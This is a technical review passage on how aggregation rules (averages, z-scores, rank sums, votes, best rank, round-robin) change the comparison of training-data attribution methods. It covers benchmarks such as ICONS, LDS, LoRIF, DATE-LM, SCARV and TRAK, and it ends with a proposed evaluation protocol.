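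As the selections improved, their average z-scores became more even across test points, with the highest falling and the lowest rising. The model improved even though the selected data scored lower on some tasks. Diminishing returns would produce this pattern, but the improvement was under two points and could be due to chance.

The procedure may also help with other kinds of scores. When the scores came from the similarity of the model's internal representations instead of gradients, BIDS raised the Llama average from 44.6 to 45.5 at the 10 percent budget. However, the study doesn't test averaging z-scores over all test points, which is a much simpler way to correct for scale, so it isn't clear that balancing tasks requires taking a maximum.

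### ICONS: counting the tasks that an example helps

*ICONS* instead favors examples that score highly for many tasks. An example gets one vote for each task where its average score is in the top 20 percent, and the method selects the examples with the most votes.

The main experiment trains the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-v1.5 model on a selected 20 percent of LLaVA-665K, a collection of about 665,000 instructions with images. The table compares ways of combining the task averages. Performance is each benchmark score as a percentage of the score after training on all the data, averaged over the ten benchmarks. The last column repeats the calculation using the individual benchmark scores in the appendix.

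| Rule across tasks | Published average | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 95.8 | 95.8 |
| Sum | 96.4 | 95.1 |
| Maximum | 96.1 | 95.5 |
| Sum of z-scores | 96.8 | 95.8 |
| Sum after dividing by each task's total | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| Round-robin over tasks | 96.7 | 96.7 |
| Best rank in any task | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Vote | 98.6 | 98.6 |

The published averages for the sum, the maximum and the sum of z-scores are 0.6 to 1.3 points higher than the averages recalculated from the benchmark scores. With the recalculated averages, no rule that combines the sizes of the attribution scores does better than random selection. Voting is still first, followed by the two rules that use ranks.

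The standard deviation was 1.2 points across three full runs with voting and 2.7 points across three random selections. The other rules have only one result each, so voting's lead of about 1.5 points over best rank could easily be noise. Its lead of about three points over the sum and the maximum is more convincing.

Dividing by each task's total is a poor test of normalization. The average scores for POPE and for GQA, a visual reasoning benchmark, are negative, so their totals are too. Dividing by a negative total reverses the ranking, so the rule as printed would favor examples that hurt those tasks. Dividing by the standard deviation avoids this problem because it is never negative.

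#### Similar tasks vote together

The benchmarks include MMBench in both English and Chinese. Their top fifths share 67 percent of their examples, so an example that helps with MMBench often gets two votes. The two account for about 60 percent of voting's lead over best rank. They also count as two of the ten results in the final average, so both the selection and the evaluation give more weight to skills that several benchmarks test. Someone who doesn't want this could give related tasks one shared vote or half a vote each.

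Voting also produces many ties. An example can get at most ten votes, so tens of thousands of examples are likely to be tied at the cutoff, and the published procedure doesn't specify which of them to keep. The average rank across tasks would be a reasonable tie-breaker, since it doesn't require the tasks' scores to be on comparable scales.

The overlaps reported in *ICONS* are hard to reconcile with its voting rule. Examples with at least one vote have 2.8 votes on average, so the fifth of the pool with the most votes must average at least 2.8. That fifth should therefore share at least 28 percent of its examples with the typical task's top fifth, but the reported overlaps range from 3.3 to 24.2 percent. Unless "overlap" has another meaning there, anyone who relies on the released subset should check its votes.

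### Choosing between shared and specialized examples

Suppose there are ten tasks. One example barely makes the top fifth for six of them, while another is the best in the pool for one task and doesn't help with the rest. Under voting, the first example ranks higher because it gets six votes and the second gets one. BIDS would probably select the second example early, because it counts only an example's largest gain at any test point.

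Which rule is better depends partly on how much the tasks have in common. In the *ICONS* experiment, 28 percent of the examples got no votes. If the ten tasks' top fifths were unrelated, about 11 percent would have got none, so the top fifths overlapped more than chance would explain. Dai and colleagues, by contrast, chose benchmarks that test skills with little overlap. Each rule may have done well partly because it suited its set of tasks, but neither study tests the other's rule.

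Agreement also varies between pairs of tasks. POPE and GQA share 60 percent of their top examples, while GQA and English MMBench share only 3.3 percent, far below the 20 percent expected from unrelated rankings. An example that suits GQA is therefore less likely than a randomly chosen one to suit MMBench. When tasks overlap this little, voting can't find much data that helps both, so the selection has to include separate examples for each.

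Voting is a good choice when the tasks overlap and you want a small, general training set. In the vision-language experiment, a single set chosen by voting did only 1.3 percent worse on average than ten separate selections, one for each benchmark. On eight other benchmarks not used in the selection, it averaged 101.6 percent of full-data performance, against 91.8 percent for random data. That comparison included other selection methods but not the other aggregation rules, so best rank might have done as well.

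BIDS or round-robin makes more sense when the tasks need different data and none can be sacrificed. For instance, a model might need to handle a rare language even if the training examples for that language help with no other task. *ICONS* acknowledges that voting may neglect unusual tasks and suggests giving some tasks more weight. That helps only if the weight is large enough to outvote the other tasks, so reserving a minimum number of examples for each task is a more direct safeguard. The remaining places can then go to the examples with the most votes.

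But giving each task its own examples doesn't guarantee a better result on the weakest task. In the vision-language experiment, the lowest score relative to full training was 94.7 percent with voting, 89.0 with best rank and 87.4 with round-robin. All three were on Chinese MMBench, which probably benefited from its similarity to the English version. An overall average hides such differences, so someone who wants balanced performance should compare each task's score with the score from a selection made for that task alone, and look at the largest shortfall.

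## Comparing attribution methods that each need an aggregator

Researchers who propose an attribution method often test it on a practical task, such as finding wrong labels or choosing fine-tuning data. If the task needs a global ranking, the test evaluates the method together with an aggregator. A different aggregator can change which method performs best, even if every attribution score stays the same.

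### A constructed reversal

Suppose a training set has four examples, where X and Y have wrong labels and U and V have correct ones. Someone scores them on four trusted test points and has time to check two labels. The table gives the scores from two attribution methods, P and Q. The two examples to check are those with the lowest averages or the highest rank sums, depending on the aggregator.

| Example | P, t1 to t4 | Average | Rank sum | Q, t1 to t4 | Average | Rank sum |
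|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, wrong label | −20, 3, 3, 4 | −2.5 | 8 | −2, −2, −2, 20 | 3.5 | 13 |
| Y, wrong label | 3, −20, 4, 3 | −2.5 | 8 | −1, −1, 20, −1 | 4.25 | 11 |
| U, clean | −1, −1, −1, −1 | −1 | 14 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 10 |
| V, clean | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 10 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 6 |

With the average, P finds both errors and Q flags the two clean examples, but the rank sum reverses these results.

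P gives each wrong label a very low score, −20, at one test point and positive scores at the other three. The −20 determines the average, but in the rank sum it is only one last place, which good ranks at the other test points outweigh. Q gives each wrong label slightly negative scores at three test points and a very high score, 20, at the fourth. The 20 raises the average enough to hide the error but barely affects the rank sum.

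Other rules give other results:

| Rule | Errors found with P | Errors found with Q |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2 | 0 |
| Average z-score | 0 | 1 |
| Rank sum | 0 | 2 |
| Positional vote, k = 2 | 0 or 1, depending on a tie | 2 |
| Lowest score at any test point | 2 | 2 |

Someone who tried only the average would conclude that P is perfect and Q is useless. With the last rule, the two methods tie.

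Real data can produce the same kind of reversal. In Vitel and Chhabra's tests on Mistral 7B, cosine scores from the second block beat TracIn scores from the classification head under averaging but lost to them under voting.

P and Q also disagree about the sign of four of the eight scores for X and Y. Enough retraining could show which method is right about those four, which would test the scores directly, without an aggregator. The most common test of this kind is the linear datamodeling score.

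### What the linear datamodeling score can't detect

The score that Park and colleagues proposed compares the outputs of retrained models with predictions made by adding up attribution scores. Let $S_1$ to $S_M$ be random subsets of the training data, all the same size, and let $f_{lj}$ be the output at test point $t_j$ of a model trained on $S_l$. The output should rise as the loss falls, so the negative loss works. The score for the test point is then

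$$\mathrm{LDS}_j=\rho\Big(\big(f_{lj}\big)_{l=1}^{M},\;\Big(\sum_{i\in S_l}A_{ij}\Big)_{l=1}^{M}\Big),$$

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. It equals 1 if the predictions put the M models in exactly the right order, and it is around 0 if they are unrelated to the outputs. The method's overall score is the average over the test points.

Park and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 retrained models are enough. They prefer this test to practical tasks such as finding mislabeled data, because those results may depend too heavily on the details of the task. The reversal above supports their concern, since the choice of aggregator is one of those details.

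However, a high score doesn't guarantee a good global ranking, because rescaling one test point's column can change the ranking without changing the score. If we multiply all of P's scores at t3 by 100, the averages become 71.75 for X, 96.5 for Y, −25.75 for U and 0 for V. Averaging P's scores identified both errors before this change but identifies neither after it.

Adding a constant to a column doesn't change the score either, because the subsets are all the same size and every prediction shifts by the same amount. But the constant can change a ranking by maximum score, and it can change which examples fall below zero.

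The score is also weak evidence of whether a method ranks the very top or bottom correctly. If each subset holds half of the training data, each prediction adds up the scores of thousands of ordinary examples, whereas a selection might use only the top 0.25 percent. A method can predict those large sums fairly well and still put the wrong examples at the top or bottom.

A small change would test the average directly. The retrained models can supply outputs for all m test points, so researchers can average each model's outputs and predict that average from the row averages $\bar A_i$:

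$$\rho\Big(\Big(\frac1m\sum_{j}f_{lj}\Big)_{l=1}^{M},\;\Big(\sum_{i\in S_l}\bar A_i\Big)_{l=1}^{M}\Big).$$

This takes no extra training, and rescaling one column can now change the result. But the result is noisier because it is a single rank correlation, not an average over hundreds of test points. With 100 subsets, its standard error is about 0.1 when the true value is near zero. It also doesn't work well for rank sums and votes, since they don't predict a loss.

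### Two removal tests in LoRIF

*LoRIF* compares its method with LoGRA, an earlier method that also projects gradients to a smaller size but stores the projected gradients in full. The comparisons include the linear datamodeling score and two tests that remove training examples and retrain GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters.

The first is the leave-one-out check on 1,024 text sequences, which took 2,550 training runs. For each of 487 test points, it correlates the estimated effects of 50 removals with the measured ones. The average correlation was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGRA, and the 95 percent intervals don't overlap. However, those intervals come from resampling only the test points, so they don't reflect how the gap might change with a different 50 removed examples.

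The second test uses the full training set of 232,585 sequences but only ten test points. For each test point, it removes the highest- or lowest-scoring examples, retrains the model with three seeds, and measures the change in perplexity on that test point. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. The table shows the average changes.

| Removed | Highest, LoRIF | Highest, LoGRA | Lowest, LoRIF | Lowest, LoGRA |
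|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 examples | +0.87 | +0.90 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| 1% | +2.87 | +2.77 | −0.68 | −0.60 |
| 10% | +7.87 | +7.63 | −2.65 | −2.50 |
| 25% | +13.11 | +12.71 | −4.25 | −4.14 |

A good ranking should harm the model most when its highest-scoring data is removed and improve it most when its lowest-scoring data is removed. LoRIF is slightly ahead in seven of the eight comparisons. Its lead exceeds the sampling error when the lowest-scoring 1, 10 or 25 percent is removed, but for the highest-scoring data it does so only at 25 percent. Removing data also shortens training, which affects the measured changes but not the comparison between the two methods.

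The second test covers the part of the ranking people use for removal and selection. The first covers 50 random examples, few of which are likely to be extreme. But both tests rank the data separately for each test point, so neither evaluates a global ranking. Removing the worst quarter of the data for one passage lowers perplexity on that passage, but some of the removed examples may have helped with the other nine passages.

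Testing global rankings would take less computation than testing a separate ranking for each test point. The second LoRIF test needs 480 retraining runs, one for each combination of two methods, ten test points, two ends of the ranking, four sizes and three seeds. With one global ranking per method, the same design needs 48 runs, so 480 would be enough to test ten aggregators with both methods.

### How two benchmarks combine the scores

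*DATE-LM* gives every attribution method the training data and the whole set of test points, and the method returns one score per training example. The benchmark then selects a subset and either trains a model on it or checks which examples it contains. Whoever supplies the method therefore also decides how to combine the test points, and the leaderboard ranks the attribution method and that decision together.

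The benchmark uses the same selection step for every method to make comparisons fairer, because additions such as diversity rules can obscure how much the attribution method contributes. An aggregator can obscure this too. Because the benchmark accepts any list of scores, someone could aggregate the same attribution matrix in several ways, submit each result, and see how much its ranking changes.

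The safety filtering task would be a good place to test subtracting the average score on a contrast set. The training set contains about 10,000 harmless conversations and fewer than 100 unsafe ones, and the benchmark selects the examples with the highest combined scores. A harder version adds safe responses to toxic prompts, such as refusals, and attribution methods do substantially worse on it. Using refusals as the contrast set might recover some of that loss. If it did, part of the drop would be due to the aggregator.

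*DATE-LM* selects pretraining data with Gumbel-top-k, which adds random noise to the scores before taking the top k, to make the selection more varied. With noise, the size of the scores matters as well as their order. Multiplying every score by ten, for example, makes the noise relatively smaller and brings the selection closer to a plain top k. Two methods with identical rankings can therefore select different training data unless their scores are on a common scale.

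*dattri* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024), a software library with its own benchmark, avoids combining test points. Its label-error task ranks training examples by self-influence. It scores the ranking by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen mislabeled example ranks above a randomly chosen clean one, so a random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

The choice of rule still matters here, because gradient cosine can find label errors but not through self-influence. As Deng and colleagues point out, the cosine between a gradient and itself is always 1, so every training example ties and the method can't do better than guessing. Gradient cosine did beat random guessing on their linear datamodeling tests with small image classifiers. When Vitel and Chhabra scored data with a single layer of Llama, cosine with voting over validation points did better than any other combination.

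The same pair of attribution method and aggregator can do well in one study and badly in another. TracIn's self-influence worked well on CIFAR-10 for Garima and colleagues, but in the *dattri* benchmark only TRAK beat guessing on that dataset. The benchmark used 5,000 training images instead of 50,000 and a different network, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

AUC also measures the whole ranking, while a person checking labels sees only the top of it. Suppose 100 of 10,000 labels are wrong, and a method ranks 500 clean examples first, then all 100 errors, then everything else. Someone who checks the first 500 labels finds no errors, even though the method's AUC is 0.95.

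### Variation between training runs

Retraining the same model with a new random seed changes the scores, and sometimes which method ranks best. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that random initialization and training account for much of the error in leave-one-out comparisons. The same randomness affects any comparison that uses one trained model per method.

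*SCARV* (2026) measures this variation for logistic regressions on word frequencies, using text datasets with duplicate or near-duplicate examples. The table shows the rank correlation between rankings of the same data from different runs. In the last column, each ranking uses the median of five runs.

| Dataset and score | Single runs | Median of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, training loss | 0.33 | 0.63 |
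| MNLI, TracIn-style | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| SST-2 with added near-duplicates, training loss | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| SST-2 with added near-duplicates, TracIn-style | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The two kinds of score differ greatly in stability. A single run may represent TracIn fairly well on MNLI, but it is a poor guide to how a loss baseline usually performs. Fine-tuned DistilBERT models, which are small transformers, gave more stable rankings, with an average correlation of 0.89 between single runs.

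*SCARV* proposes a method that also pools scores within groups of similar examples. This pooling helped when there were only one or two runs to combine. With three or more, the best rule that ignored the groups, usually the mean or the rank sum over runs, was more stable in all 18 settings.

In the main test on synthetic near-duplicates, the mean and the rank sum over runs gave almost the same stability, 0.947 and 0.945, whereas switching between them reversed the result at the start of this section. This is probably because training runs are repeated measurements of the same quantity, so their differences are mostly noise, while test points measure different quantities, and how to weigh them depends on the purpose of the ranking.

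It therefore makes sense to average over seeds, separately for each training example and test point, before applying the aggregator. The order matters for ranks and votes, though not for plain averages, because ranking each run's noisy scores first discards the sizes that would have helped the noise cancel. If one run's scores are much larger than the others', they need rescaling before averaging.

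Stable rankings aren't necessarily accurate. In a test with wrong labels on SST-2, the full *SCARV* method produced the most repeatable sets of suspects, but the median had the highest AUC. The overlap between sets from different runs was 0.26 for single runs, 0.43 for the median and 0.47 for full *SCARV*. The AUCs were 0.68, 0.72 and 0.69, respectively.

### When TRAK preserves a ranking

Approximations inside an attribution method can also favor some aggregators over others. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) works out how large TRAK's errors are in two extreme cases. The test point is either identical to the training example, so the influence should be large, or unrelated to it, so the influence should be small.

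Let n be the number of training examples and B the length of the true parameter vector, which the analysis assumes is much larger than 1. Up to small factors, the true influence is of order B²/n in the first case and at most of order B/n in the second. Treating the network as linear introduces errors as large as the influence in both cases, so TRAK doesn't preserve the exact ranking. But influences in the first case remain about B times as large as those in the second, so TRAK can still separate the two groups.

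Random projection can remove that separation. If TRAK reduces gradients from d numbers to k, strong influences shrink by a factor of about k/d, but weak ones shrink by only about $\sqrt{k/d}$. The ratio between them falls from B to

$$B\sqrt{k/d},$$

so k has to be much larger than d/B².

In a simulation with 200 parameters, Tong and colleagues divide the 5th percentile of the strong influences by the 95th percentile of the weak ones, so a ratio below 1 means the groups overlap. The ratio is 1.66 for the true influences. With TRAK, it falls from 1.42 at k = 150 to 1.11 at k = 100, 0.89 at k = 50 and 0.42 at k = 20.

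They don't study aggregators, but their result affects which one to choose. Best rank and round-robin depend on the few highest scores in each column, which TRAK can still identify if k is large enough. The rank sum depends on the order of all the examples, including the weak ones that TRAK easily misorders.

Projection also distorts averages because it shrinks strong scores more than weak ones. If k is 1 percent of d, strong scores become about 100 times smaller and weak ones about ten times smaller. Suppose an example has one score of 100 and sixty scores of −1, for a total of 40. If the signs stay the same, projection leaves one score of 1 and sixty of −0.1, for a total of −5, so an example that helps overall looks harmful.

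The main theorems apply only to models with fewer parameters than training examples, and most modern networks have far more. The theorems also concern the absolute size of a training example's influence on one prediction, so they don't separate helpful examples from harmful ones. Experiments on CIFAR-10 images gave qualitatively similar results.

A comparison should at least use similar projection sizes for all methods. In *LoRIF*, LoGRA's linear datamodeling score rises from 0.14 to 0.31 when the projected gradients become 16 times as large. LoGRA and LoRIF differ much less at their largest storage budgets, where they score 0.31 and 0.34.

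### A protocol for comparing methods

The aim is to find out whether one attribution method is better in general or only with certain aggregators. The steps below use separate sets of examples for scoring, choosing the aggregator and the final test.

1. **Compute the full attribution matrix for every method.** Use the same trained models, layers and test points, and similar projection sizes. Check the signs, and save the scores from each training seed separately.

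2. **Cross every method with the same aggregators.** A reasonable set is the average, the average z-score, the rank sum, best rank and the positional vote, with the same k and the same rule for ties. For selection, add round-robin. Nayak and colleagues used this approach for one half of the problem when they held LESS scores fixed and varied the rule.

3. **Compare the selections before retraining.** For each pair of rankings, count how many of the top k (or bottom k) examples they share. Two random selections of 30 percent of the data share about 30 percent of their members, so compare the overlap with that figure, not with zero. If two rules choose 98 percent of the same examples, training on both selections will reveal little.

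4. **Include baselines that need no attribution.** Delete or select the same number of examples at random, with a new draw for each seed, and also rank the data by training loss. Add self-influence if the task is to find label errors. Test the model trained on all the data as well, but remember that it has had more training steps. For safety filtering, include a classifier that reads the examples, since *DATE-LM* found that such baselines can match or beat attribution.

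5. **Retrain with several seeds.** Within each seed, use the same initial parameters for every selection, and keep the examples that selections share in the same order. The differences between selections are then less noisy than the individual results. Four methods, five aggregators and five seeds take 100 runs, plus the baselines, so it helps to discard near-identical selections in step 3.

6. **Choose each method's aggregator on the second set, then use the final test once.** Picking the winner on the final test rewards whoever tried the most rules. If ten equally good rules had independent errors of one percentage point, the best of them would appear about 1.5 points better than it really was. Give every method the same number of attempts.

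7. **Resample the test points as well as the seeds.** Draw the scoring test points again with replacement, recompute the global rankings, and record how often each example stays in the selection. This needs no new gradients. In the constructed example, dropping t1 is enough to change P's suspects under averaging from X and Y to Y and U. Resample the final test examples separately, because they contribute their own error.

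8. **Report results for each group of test points.** List every task, language or type of error alongside the overall average. BIDS is a good example of why: most of its clear advantage over random selection came from a single benchmark.

The main result should be a table with one row per method and one column per aggregator, with an error estimate in each cell. If one method leads in every column, it is probably better for that task and dataset. If the leader varies by column, the results only support claims about specific pairs of method and aggregator. The table should also show how much accuracy changes with the aggregator compared with the method. If the aggregator has the larger effect, improving it may help more than a better approximation to the Hessian.
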